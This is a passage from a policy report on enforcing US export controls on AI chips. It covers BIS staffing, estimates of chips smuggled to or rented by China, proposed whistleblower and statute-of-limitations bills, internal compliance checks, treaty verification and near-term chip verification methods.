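Intelligence agencies can learn things that don't appear in a company's order files. According to MeriTalk, CNN reported that intercepts had revealed the relationship between Jensen Huang and Alice Huang. A compliance analyst at Nvidia could hardly have learned this from Megaspeed's forms.

According to Chung (2025), in *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence*, BIS gets information about compliance irregularly, in one-off reports that arrive by email or telephone, often after a violation. Chung, a former intelligence officer, wants about ten analysts from agencies such as the CIA to work inside BIS, and wants the government to declassify some findings so that exporters know which shell companies to look for. Those findings would help staff who are being deceived more than another training course would. Chung concedes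 that companies may disclose less to BIS if they think intelligence agencies will read what they submit, and proposes keeping compliance reports separate from intelligence work.

A laboratory can buy a product and take it apart without anyone's consent. TechInsights could identify TSMC's dies because they were inside a Huawei processor, where they should not have been. Taking the product apart is less useful for a smuggled Nvidia chip, which looks the same as a legal one. Investigators would have to match its serial number to the seller's records to learn who first bought it.

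Finished AI models may also contain detectable traces of the banned chips used to train them. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* reports that a former OpenAI researcher claimed in November 2026 to have forensic evidence that leading Chinese models were trained on banned Nvidia chips. Even if the claim is right, the evidence would probably not show whether the developers had smuggled the chips or rented them abroad, and renting them abroad was generally legal at the time.

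Prosecutors can obtain private messages, which are often the only evidence of what an employee knew, but this takes years. BIS has asked Congress to extend the time limit for bringing export cases from five years to ten, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*.

Investigators may find violations and get no further, so a shortage of cases does not prove that staff are doing their job. Four unnamed people familiar with Commerce's enforcement arm told CBS News that dozens of inquiries into Nvidia chips came almost to a halt in 2025, and that frustrated investigators began taking them to the FBI. One former law enforcement official said the Super Micro case had started at BIS. A spokesman for Lutnick called any claim that he interfered "completely false" (CBS News, *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*).

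### The size of BIS

Congress gave BIS $235 million for fiscal 2026. In July, Kessler (2026) told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in *FY27 BIS Budget* that the bureau's enforcement unit had $122 million of that and 299 positions. He said the unit's resources were "spread too thin" and asked for more than twice as many positions.

Fewer than 200 of the enforcement staff are special agents, who investigate cases. In June 2025 each agent had on average 26 cases and 19 leads, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). An agent who works about 220 days a year therefore has roughly five days for each case or lead.

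The number of officers abroad is less clear. Tom's Hardware reported that a Senate inquiry counted 11 worldwide, and Axios (2025) gave 12 in June 2025. Kessler said 25 in July 2026, but RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026) put the number at about a dozen in November. Kessler may have been counting funded posts that were not yet filled. Even 25 officers would each have to cover seven or eight countries.

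BIS grew from 403 funded positions in fiscal 2013 to 585 in fiscal 2024, according to the congressional auditor GAO, which also found that BIS had no long-term plan for its workforce. Much of the recent money went to controls against Russia and a new office for supply-chain security. Former officials estimate that up to 50 skilled employees have left over 18 months. Those departures equal less than a tenth of the 2024 positions, but they include experts in semiconductors and export enforcement, whom BIS cannot replace quickly.

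Commerce also assigned some BIS agents to guard Lutnick, according to RedState, which cited The Atlantic. The department confirmed temporary assignments, citing threats against the secretary. Three or four agents typically served at a time, about 2 per cent of the total, so the assignments probably had little effect on enforcement overall, though they may have delayed particular cases.

No public count exists of the AI chips exported from the United States and Taiwan, but a rough estimate is possible. Researchers usually measure computing power in H100 equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed by that of an H100. Leading chip designers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, and about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, according to the Institute for Progress. That leaves about 5 million abroad. If 25 officers did nothing but count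 chips, at 1,000 a day each, they would need 200 working days to see them all once. The number of physical chips is lower, because a newer chip such as Nvidia's B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, but officers also have to check machine tools, aircraft parts and all other controlled goods.

Schneider and colleagues proposed checking a random sample of chips instead. Sellers would register each chip with BIS under a unique number and report any resales or losses, and inspectors would ask the registered owners to show them particular chips. If a share *p* of the chips is missing, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one missing chip is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The proposed 5,000 checks a year would give a 90 per cent chance of detecting a loss of about one chip in 2,200. Out of 5 million chips, that is about 2,300, enough for a small supercomputer. They estimated that the program would cost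 under $5 million a year. Inspectors would still need consent to enter, and would have to read the number from the chip itself, since someone could put a label on a dummy chip.

### Who found the known cases

| Case | Who first raised the alarm | When | Time since the first shipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries | The company, which reported itself | Probably late 2022 | About 20 months |
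| TSMC and Sophgo | A laboratory, though TSMC may also have noticed a suspicious order | October 2024 | 10 to 21 months |
| Megaspeed (diversion not proven) | The Commerce Department's own monitoring | 2024 | Under two years |
| Super Micro (one guilty plea, other charges untested) | The company's compliance staff | By late 2024 | Probably about a year or less |
| Servers in Keelung (charges untested) | Taiwanese customs officers | Before August 2026 | Not public; 74 of 130 servers got through |
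| Earthmade (charges untested) | Not public | Arrest in October 2026 | About three years to the arrest |
| Microsoft's digital escorts (not an export case) | Journalists | July 2025 | Nearly 10 years after the practice began |

Cadence and Applied Materials are missing because it is not clear who first alerted investigators to them.

Company staff raised the alarm in two of the five export cases where the source is known. Even if these five were a random sample, which they are not, the true share could be anywhere from 5 to 85 per cent. When staff refuse a smuggler at the start, there is usually no case to record, so the table is bound to make staff look worse than they are. It probably also makes detection look faster than it is, because the schemes that take longest to detect have not been found yet.

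Raising the alarm does not always stop the shipments either, as Super Micro's compliance staff allegedly found.

### How many chips smugglers got through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total, including schemes that nobody has found, at 660,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of the computing power in China and 3 per cent of the world's.

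Epoch combined two estimates. The supply-side estimate starts with indictments and press investigations, which together allege that about 282,000 H100 equivalents were diverted. Epoch lowered this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling.

The second adjustment, for undetected smuggling, matters most. If 150,000 of the alleged H100 equivalents really arrived, and investigators and journalists detected 80 per cent of all smuggling, the total would be about 190,000. At a detection rate of 25 per cent it would be 600,000, and at 10 per cent it would be 1.5 million. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chips, so Epoch borrowed from research on tax evasion, where it is about 25 per cent, and corporate fraud, where it is about 33 per cent. Its central estimate from this method is 530,000.

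The other estimate starts with vendors in China, where trading in these chips is legal. Epoch multiplies the likely number of vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year, which it puts at about 200 to 12,000. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling and gets a total of about 700,000 chips.

Much of this method comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Together the listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS warned that the sellers' figures were patchy and probably unreliable. The Financial Times's July 2025 report, *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, used contracts, which are firmer evidence, to estimate that Chinese distributors had sold more than $1 billion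 worth of restricted chips in three months.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a lower total than Epoch. It also estimates how much computing power Chinese companies use remotely, as King does:

| Estimate | What it covers | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Chips smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 chips | About 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Smuggled through 2025 | 452,000 H100 equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
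| Epoch AI | Smuggled through 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk | Remote access | 1.03 million H100 equivalents | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| King | Remote access | None given | 670,000 to 9 million |

The overlap between the three smuggling estimates is weaker confirmation than it looks, because ChinaTalk began with the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch used parts of the CNAS model. The estimates also depend heavily on a few cases. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for almost 90 per cent of the diversion that Epoch could document, and neither case has been tried. When the Super Micro charges became public, ChinaTalk's central estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000.

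Random checks could greatly narrow Epoch's range of about 6 to 32 per cent of the 5 million H100 equivalents outside the United States. If the true share were 13 per cent, about 400 checks would measure it to within 3 or 4 percentage points. They would also show which sellers' chips go missing most often, and so whose staff BIS should question first. The existing estimates cannot do this because they do not separate chips that left with an insider's help from those that left on a false form.

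### How much China rents

Remote access was mostly legal until November 2026, so the rented total does not count as a failure by staff. It does show how much work staff now have under the remote-access rule. In December 2025, China's Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). That is nearly 50 times the amount that now requires a licence.

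ChinaTalk added up the known overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies, the largest of which is a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Malaysia, and then allowed for unreported ones. King calculated an upper limit on how much computing power China could be renting. She started with the 20 million H100 equivalents sold worldwide and subtracted those owned by companies that don't rent them out and those used by American AI laboratories, which left about 9 million. Her lower figure of 670,000 comes from reported deals, and she thinks the true number is probably close to it.

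Chinese companies seem able to use these chips for large training runs. Carnegie reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in South-East Asian data centres. ChinaTalk doubted that such runs were possible, because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with others in the same building.

The cloud providers could replace most of this guesswork by disclosing, from their billing records, what share of their computing power serves companies based in China. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American providers for that figure, and none would give it. As far as King knows, they have not given it to the government either.

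### Whether enforcement is rigorous

BIS and Nvidia both say that enforcement is strong. Kessler told Congress that BIS penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and that companies no longer treated the controls as a cost of doing business. Higher fines may well make managers more careful, but they mostly punish old conduct (the Applied Materials shipments ended in 2022), so they are weak evidence of how carefully staff check customers now.

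Sun's guilty plea in the Super Micro case has made it hard to maintain that there is "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Nvidia had long insisted on this, according to the Financial Times's July 2025 report. Nvidia has a better argument, which is that building data centres from smuggled products makes no technical sense. ChinaTalk agrees that large clusters may be hard to run without Nvidia's support, so a smuggled chip may be worth less to its owner than a legal one.

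King also thinks the controls on sales are working on the whole, because she expects China to own less than 5 per cent as much computing power as the United States in 2026. Whether the smuggling estimates support her depends on how much China would have bought without the controls. If it would have bought 5 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, a quarter of world sales, smuggling of 660,000 means the controls kept out 87 per cent of that amount, or 66 per cent if ChinaTalk's figure for rented chips is also counted. If China would have bought only 2 million, those shares fall to 67 and 16 per cent.

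## Making staff more dependable

Governments can try to make company staff more reliable without taking enforcement work away from them. They can pay employees who report violations, allow or require companies to report suspicious customers, keep sales managers out of the checks, choose whose employees run a data centre, and hire more officers to supervise company staff. Members of Congress have introduced bills containing several of these ideas, but none had become law by early December 2026. Any that have not passed both chambers by 3 January 2027 will lapse.

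### Rewards for whistleblowers

An order manager who notices a suspicious sale today gains little by telling BIS and may lose their job. Under the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, someone who gives BIS original information could receive between 10 and 30 per cent of any fine BIS collects as a result. The bill covers foreigners as well as Americans, and people could report anonymously, although BIS could ask for a name before it pays. BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report is credible and, if so, to open a formal investigation. A whistleblower who proved retaliation in court would get their job back, legal costs and twice the lost wages.

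The bill mainly addresses whether staff want to stop a violation. It also helps the government find out what staff did, because an employee's report does not pass through the company's files.

It is modelled on the reward programme that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, has run since 2011. The *Issue Brief* from IAPS, a think tank that supports the bill, credits the programme with helping to generate more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade and says it has drawn reports from over 130 countries. According to the brief, the limited research on the programme's effects suggests that it reduced accounting fraud and deterred insider trading.

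The SEC must pay a whistleblower who qualifies, but under the Senate's bill BIS "may" pay. An engineer would therefore risk a career for an award that BIS could decide not to pay. A tip that leads officers to seize a shipment might also earn nothing, because awards under the bill are based only on fines.

Suppose that reporting costs an employee $1 million in lost earnings, and that BIS awards the minimum of 10 per cent of the fine. A fine the size of Applied Materials' $252 million would bring an award of $25.2 million, so the employee would gain on average from reporting if the chance of receiving the award were above 4 per cent. A fine the size of GlobalFoundries' $500,000 would bring $50,000, so the employee would lose money even if the award were certain. The incentive is therefore strongest inside large companies with American assets. IAPS concedes that it is weaker at small resellers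 in places like Singapore and Malaysia, because these firms may be unable to pay a large fine and are hard for BIS to pursue.

Some people report anyway. According to IAPS, an anonymous tip led to Singapore's arrest of three people in March 2025 over $390 million worth of AI servers.

The employees most likely to recognise a violation face extra conditions for an award. The bill bars awards for information that people obtained through compliance or internal audit work. They can still receive one if they reasonably believed that the company was obstructing an investigation, if reporting was necessary to stop "significant financial harm", or if they had told a supervisor or senior compliance officer at least 120 days earlier. The bar is sensible because a compliance officer should fix problems rather than save them up for a reward. But the exception for financial harm, which resembles one in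 the SEC's rules, fits investor fraud better than chip smuggling, because smuggling makes the seller money. The 120-day wait is also long, given that prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that half a billion dollars' worth of servers were diverted in about three weeks.

The protection against retaliation also has a gap. The bill defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the Commerce Department. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that a similar definition in securities law excluded employees who had complained only to their employer. An analyst fired after telling a manager about a false end-user form might therefore have no claim under this bill.

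Employees abroad may have less protection. In 2014 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by a Taiwanese compliance officer who said that Siemens had fired him for reporting suspected bribery in China, because the securities law's protection did not apply abroad. The Senate's bill would let foreigners collect awards but does not expressly protect them from employers outside the United States.

IAPS argues that insiders' reports would be useful to BIS even though it already has more leads than it can follow, because they usually contain better evidence. The extra work looks manageable. If BIS received 1,000 credible reports a year and spent five days on each, they would take up about 11 per cent of its agents' time.

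A harder problem is that BIS may have good evidence and still not act, as its critics say happened with Megaspeed. Some American laws let a private person sue the wrongdoer on the government's behalf. Lawfare points out that this bill instead follows the SEC's approach, under which only the agency can investigate and collect penalties. If BIS's leaders stalled a case, the whistleblower could only ask for the updates the bill promises every 90 days. Allowing private lawsuits would let whistleblowers act when BIS doesn't, but it could also expose intelligence sources and let individuals interfere in relations with China.

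BIS could keep some of the money as well. IAPS wanted the fines to pay only for awards and running the programme, so that BIS would have no reason to seek unjust penalties. The Senate's text lets BIS pay outstanding awards and then spend the rest on general enforcement, though unused money goes to the Treasury at the end of each year.

People with evidence of chip smuggling already have a few other routes, but each fits export cases poorly. The Treasury's reward programme covers sanctions and money laundering, and a BIS fine alone does not qualify for an award. National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations* also lists a Justice Department pilot programme and private suits under the False Claims Act, which concern money owed to or paid by the government.

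The Senate passed the whistleblower bill on 20 May 2026 and sent it to the House. The bill passed unanimously, according to *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, from the Office of Sen. Mike Rounds. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach three other chip bills to the annual defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

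### Ten years to bring a case

The government has five years from a violation to bring an export case. The U.S. Senate's *Ten-Year Statute of Limitations for Export Control Violations* (2026) would double that for civil penalties and criminal charges. Its sponsors, Jon Husted and Mark Warner, say that Chinese smuggling operations often take more than five years to uncover and prosecute, IANS reports. Congress made the same change for sanctions cases in April 2024, according to Thompson Hine's *New Legislation Extends U.S. Sanctions Enforcement Period to Ten Years* (2024). A House committee approved its version of the export bill 44 to 0, according to The Lobby's *H.R. 8202*. The Senate bill, introduced in August, was still in committee.

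The known cases show why five years can be too short. Applied Materials settled in 2026 over shipments that began in November 2020, presumably after agreeing to extend the deadline, as companies negotiating a settlement often do. BIS's time to penalise TSMC for the dies it made for Sophgo will start to run out in 2028.

A longer period could also change whether a seller expects to profit. The seller in the earlier example profits on average from a forbidden sale if the chance of discovery is below 15 per cent. If investigators have a 2.5 per cent chance of discovering the sale in any year, the chance over five years is 1 − 0.975^5, or about 12 per cent, which is low enough for the seller to take the risk. Over ten years the chance rises to about 22 per cent, and the seller would lose money on average.

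This probably overstates the benefit. Evidence is harder to find as time passes, and exporters generally have to keep records for only five years, which the bill does not change. The Treasury extended its record-keeping period to ten years after the 2024 sanctions law, and BIS would need to do the same.

A sales director also has little reason to worry about a fine that the company might pay in nine years, when somebody else will probably be running the department. Individuals can still be prosecuted after they change jobs, so the extension matters more for executives who know they are breaking the law than for staff who are careless. The extension also allows BIS to act more slowly.

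### Voluntary and compulsory reporting

When cloud staff suspect a customer of misuse, their employer may not be able to lawfully tell the government. The Stored Communications Act of 1986, which protects people's email and other online data, generally bars providers from giving customers' records to officials without legal process. The Cloud Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar announced on 26 June 2026, would let providers tell the Commerce Department when they suspect misuse by customers linked to American adversaries.

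Accounts of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* (2026), dated 30 June, differ. Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026) describes the reporting as voluntary but quotes Moolenaar saying the bill "will require" providers to verify who their users are. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) also reports that it would impose know-your-customer rules. A bill can require providers to check identities while letting them choose whether to report suspicions, and these two provisions would affect staff quite differently.

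Voluntary reporting costs little and removes a legal risk. An account analyst who wants to report a customer would no longer have to persuade the company's lawyers to risk breaking a privacy law. But the company still has to want to report, and a provider that earns $35 million from an order has a strong reason to decide its suspicions are too weak to mention.

Suppose ten providers each have one customer who is misusing their chips, and four of the providers report it to the Commerce Department. The department cannot distinguish the six silent providers from others that have nothing to report. If reporting were compulsory, the department could investigate a silent provider and fine it for not reporting misuse. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, wants compulsory know-your-customer checks and clear authority to enforce them.

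Compulsory reporting can produce too many reports. American banks have to report suspicious transactions, and financial companies filed about 4.6 million such reports in the 2023 fiscal year. The economist Előd Takáts has argued that a bank that fears a fine for failing to report will report almost anything, which makes each report less informative to investigators. He concludes that larger fines can make the reports less useful.

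Cloud providers have relatively few customers worth reporting. A government could require them to report facts such as the name, owners and chip-hours of every customer above a high threshold, and make reporting suspicions voluntary. Billing staff can supply most of those facts without judging whether a customer is honest, though the owners' names would still come from the customer. A regulator can compare the total chip-hours reported with the number of chips in the data center.

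Neither kind of report is much use if BIS cannot act on it. The Cloud Security Act is aimed at American data centres, where a Chinese company may well be allowed to train ordinary commercial models, since the remote-access rule seems not to apply there. A provider that reported such training could lose the customer to a competitor that did not, and BIS would have no clear power to stop either provider from serving that customer.

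### Checks that one manager cannot switch off

Banks and accounting departments have long divided sensitive jobs so that nobody can complete one alone. Under this separation of duties, different people start a transaction, approve it and check it afterwards. In a chip sale, the account manager could take the order, a compliance officer could release it, and an engineer from another department could inspect the site. Two-person approval is a narrower measure that keeps a hold in place until two managers agree to lift it.

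These measures are meant to ensure that staff who want to stop a sale have the power to do so. Take three independent checks that each catch 70 per cent of violations. They all miss a violation in 0.3^3, or 2.7 per cent, of cases. If there is a 10 per cent chance that one manager can disable all three, the company misses 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.027, or about 12.4 per cent. Most of the failures then come from the manager, so making the checks better hardly helps:

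| Arrangement | Violations missed |
|---|---|
| Three checks that nobody can disable | 2.7% |
| A 10% chance that one manager disables all three | 12.4% |
| The same, but each check catches 90% instead of 70% | 10.1% |
| Two managers must agree to disable them, each willing in 10% of cases, independently | 3.7% |
| Two must agree, and the second goes along with the first half the time | 7.6% |

A second signature is much less useful if the first manager chooses, pays or promotes the second signer. An approver in another country with a separate budget is a better choice than a deputy in the same office.

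Extra approvals also delay honest customers. If each of three people wrongly holds 5 per cent of lawful orders, about 14 per cent will be wrongly held at least once. A company can tolerate this more easily on large chip orders, where a few days' delay matters little relative to the price, than on small cloud accounts.

American law mostly leaves such arrangements to the company. BIS publishes advice on compliance programmes but does not generally require exporters to have one, let alone specify who may lift a hold. It has more often imposed conditions after a violation, as in 2023, when it required Seagate to undergo several years of audits. Financial law goes further. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, a listed company's outside auditor has had to answer to a committee of independent directors.

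An outside auditor does not share the sales department's targets, but usually wants the client to hire it again next year. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied this problem in a experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. For one common pollutant, those auditors reported that about 7 per cent of plants broke the limit, while independent measurements showed that about 59 per cent did.

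The researchers randomly assigned some factories to a different system. Each of these factories got a randomly chosen auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year accurate auditors earned a bonus. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from assigning auditors at random.

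BIS could use the same approach to audit large server buyers. Sellers would pay into a pool, and BIS or an independent body would choose the auditor and repeat a sample of the inspections. Auditing chips is harder than measuring smoke, since a buyer can move servers after the visit or fill a warehouse with dummy servers. But an auditor the sales team did not choose is less likely to tell it in advance what the inspection will cover.

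Taking compliance officers out of the sales department helps only when the rest of the company doesn't share that department's interest in selling more. The Global Trade Group at Applied Materials had its own job and expertise, but it still helped devise the plan that BIS penalised. A compliance officer who answers to the board gains some protection from a sales director, but board members also want the company to grow.

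### American operators in the Gulf

A government that licenses a foreign data centre can also influence whose employees run it. When the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the Commerce Department said American companies would operate the data centres there. Under the plan for Stargate UAE, the first large project on the site, the Emirati company G42 would build the facility, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it.

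An American operator's staff have more reason to follow American rules and stop violations than a local company's staff do, because their employer has assets that an American court can reach and depends on the United States for future chips. BIS can also check what the staff did more easily, because it can question people at the operator's headquarters without asking another government.

The operating conditions rest on contracts, export licences and agreements between governments, and much of the detail is confidential. They also do not cover every sale. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved chip exports to two Gulf buyers, G42 and the Saudi state-backed company Humain. Each could buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips and had to meet security and reporting requirements.

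Staff at American companies will not necessarily turn away Chinese customers. Oracle's cluster for ByteDance in Malaysia, for example, was generally legal before the remote-access rule. If the US government wants an operator to refuse such customers, it has to make refusal a condition of the licence or rely on a rule that already requires it.

The host country also has considerable power over the operator. The operator's employees need visas, the building needs local electricity, and the police answer to the host government. If relations broke down, engineers in the United States might be able to suspend accounts remotely, but they could not recover the chips. The operator is much better able to watch for ordinary diversion than to resist the host government.

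### More specialists at BIS

The government can judge company staff better if its own people understand the work. The U.S. Senate's *BIS STRENGTH Act* (2026) would let BIS hire up to 25 specialists from outside the civil service, without the usual hiring procedures and at higher pay. Each could serve up to five years, and the hiring power would end five years after the bill became law. BIS would review its skill gaps each year and report to Congress on what the specialists achieved.

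A former chip engineer at BIS could challenge a foundry's transistor estimate or recognise that a customer's cooling system is too small for its order. This would mainly help the government check whether company staff did their job. wtfvote.us' *BIS STRENGTH Act* records that a House committee approved a version of the bill by 42 votes to 2 in April 2026. The senators introduced their version in August.

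Twenty-five people are about 4 per cent of the positions BIS had in 2024, and half the number of skilled employees who former officials estimate have left. The bill provides no money, so BIS would have to pay them from its existing budget. The bill also caps their total pay at the vice president's salary, and a senior chip designer can easily earn more than that in industry.

The short appointments also carry a risk, because a specialist who plans to return to Nvidia or TSMC in five years might not want to annoy them now. The bill keeps the ordinary ethics and conflict-of-interest rules, which can stop an official from handling a former employer's case but are less effective at stopping an official from favoring a company they hope to work for later.

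Another bill would set a minimum number of officers who visit buyers. In July 2025 Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove proposed requiring at least 20 export control officers abroad, up from 11, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS* (2025). If Kessler's figure of 25 is right, BIS already has more than that, but a legal minimum would prevent later cuts below 20.

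### Staff as witnesses to a treaty

BIS can fine an American company that lies to it. Two rival governments that agreed to limit AI development would have no such power over each other, so they would need another way to check compliance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification for rules on projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. One layer uses security features inside the chips, and two use devices attached to them. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence, which all depend on people.

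Inspectors would need to know whether a country was using its declared data centres only as it said, and whether it had hidden any others. They could interview several engineers separately about a training run and compare their answers with one another and with the logs. A construction manager, an electricity planner or a chip buyer might know about a hidden site that doesn't appear in any log.

Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, while the technical layers need much more research before they would be hard to evade. But they say it is unclear how effective any of the three human layers would be. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Interviews depend on how well people lie, and Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse any improved lie detector. Intelligence agencies can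 work without the other side's consent, but third countries may find their claims hard to verify.

When many people know about a forbidden project, a report can be likely even if each of them is afraid to make one. If 200 people know and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 per cent. If harsh punishment cuts each person's chance to 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one report falls to about 18 per cent, but with 2,000 people it rises again to about 86 per cent. A government hiding such a project would therefore try to keep the group small, choose loyal people, and tell most of the others too little to recognise a violation.

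People have disclosed such programmes at great personal risk. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a technician, gave a British newspaper photographs from inside Israel's secret nuclear plant. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. In 1992 the Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov revealed that Moscow had developed new nerve agents, shortly before Russia signed the treaty banning chemical weapons. The authorities arrested and tried him for disclosing state secrets but dropped the case in 1994. In both cases one person with the right access was enough to expose the programme, though nobody knows how many others in the same position stayed silent.

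A treaty could try to protect staff who report violations. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who campaigned for nuclear disarmament, proposed that treaties require governments to make reporting violations every citizen's legal right and duty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to work on superintelligence, included an article on whistleblowers in its 2025 draft treaty. But any such article relies on a government that is hiding a data centre to keep its promise to protect the engineer who reveals it. China's counter-espionage law, as amended in 2023, covers data and documents relating to national security even when they are not formally secret, so Beijing could treat almost any detail about a large cluster as protected.

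American rewards would not solve this. An informant in Shenzhen would have trouble hiding a sudden payment of several million dollars, and a lawyer in Washington could not protect the informant's parents. The U.S. Senate's whistleblower bill would also let the Commerce Department share an informant's identity with foreign law enforcement, subject to any confidentiality assurances the department considers appropriate. Informants in a state that punishes disclosure would need at least a firm promise that their identities won't be shared this way without their consent, and probably a way to leave with their families.

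In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors in Iraq the right to interview scientists privately and to take them and their families out of the country. The inspectors hardly used this power before the war began four months later. Iraqi scientists said that the weapons programmes had ended, which turned out to be largely true, but many officials abroad assumed they were lying out of fear. When a state is known to punish people for speaking honestly, inspectors may not believe staff even when they tell the truth.

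The most promising witnesses are people who have already left. Engineers change jobs, study abroad and emigrate, and what they remember about a data centre's size or purpose can stay useful for years. A government can respond by stopping engineers from travelling. The Information reported in March 2025 that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports, apparently to protect its secrets.

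## Checks built into chips, and the people they still need

Rewards, audits and treaties all depend on people deciding to check, refuse or report. A hardware-enabled mechanism, a function built into a chip or its firmware that reports on or limits the chip's use, would do part of that work automatically. Few such mechanisms are in service, so for about the next year governments can mostly choose between better ways of organising people, along with one or two automatic checks.

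### What BIS could have within a year

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe ten mechanisms that they think BIS could have working in about a year. They based their ratings of these mechanisms on their own judgement rather than on tests.

| Mechanism | Rated effectiveness | Whose honesty or care it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing chips through export documents | Low | Everyone who wrote the documents |
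| On-site inspection | High | Inspectors, and the staff who show them round |
| Inspection by fixed video cameras | Medium | Technicians who install the cameras |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Medium | The employee who carries the camera |
| Random requests to return a chip | High | Clerks who keep the chip register, and embassy staff who examine the chip |
| Location check by signal delay | High | The chipmaker's engineers, and operators of the servers |
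| Stricter know-your-customer checks | Medium | The seller's compliance staff |
| Audits of those customer checks | Medium | Auditors, and sellers who say which customers to audit |
| Comparing declared use with line of business | Low | The customer, and an auditor who knows the country |
| Audits of the computing power a cloud provider supplies | Medium | The provider's billing and operations staff |

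An auditor picks chips at random and uses invoices, waybills and warehouse receipts to trace each one from the manufacturer to its final building. The trail usually becomes harder to follow at resale, because a few large distributors sell to many small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald therefore expect the method to show mainly whether American companies are selling directly to forbidden customers.

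An on-site inspector needs a list of the chips that should be there, but current record-keeping rules do not require most buyers to keep one. After the alleged deception in the Super Micro inspection, Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to check their guides' identities against names submitted in advance, look for altered labels and make sure the machines work. The strongest test is to switch on a chip and have it sign a message with its built-in key, which a dummy cannot do.

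Inspecting by video is cheaper. Nuclear inspectors already leave sealed cameras in some facilities, but a data centre could now replace the footage with AI-generated video in real time. The cameras would therefore have to sign their footage cryptographically, and each would have to be in view of another camera. In a video walkthrough, an employee carries the camera while a remote auditor gives instructions, such as to open a particular rack or hold up a code. The employee cannot rehearse for these requests but still controls where the camera points.

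For a return request, BIS would pick a serial number at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to an American embassy or consulate. This would disturb data centres very little, since operators already replace faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45 per cent a year in one study of 1,056 Nvidia chips. If a tenth of a buyer's chips were missing, 22 requests would have a 90 per cent chance of including at least one of them. However, an owner could have time to fly a smuggled chip back before the deadline, because a flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours. The courier's record of where it collected the parcel may therefore be better evidence than the date of arrival.

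Stricter customer checks would search commercial databases for hidden owners, and would be only as reliable as those databases. An outside auditor could confirm that the seller had made the checks. A seller could leave a large customer out of what it tells the auditor, so BIS would compare the audit reports with shipping records to find omissions. Comparing a customer's declared use with its business might catch a small biology laboratory that orders thousands of chips, but not a front company with a plausible business plan.

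In the last mechanism, auditors check the billing records and allocation logs that show how much computing each cloud customer received. The same logs would show the capacity that the November rule limits.

Many of these jobs would go to auditors accredited by BIS, but no accreditation system exists yet. Avellar and Grunewald also concede that most of their mechanisms rely to some degree on trust in the exporter or the chip's owner, who supplies the documents and lets inspectors in. They argue that each mechanism makes cheating harder, and that the difficulties compound. This is true when a cheat has to defeat each check separately, but much less so when one insider prepares the evidence for several of them. The problem affects the return request and the location check least, because their evidence comes from the chip.

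### How a delay limits a distance

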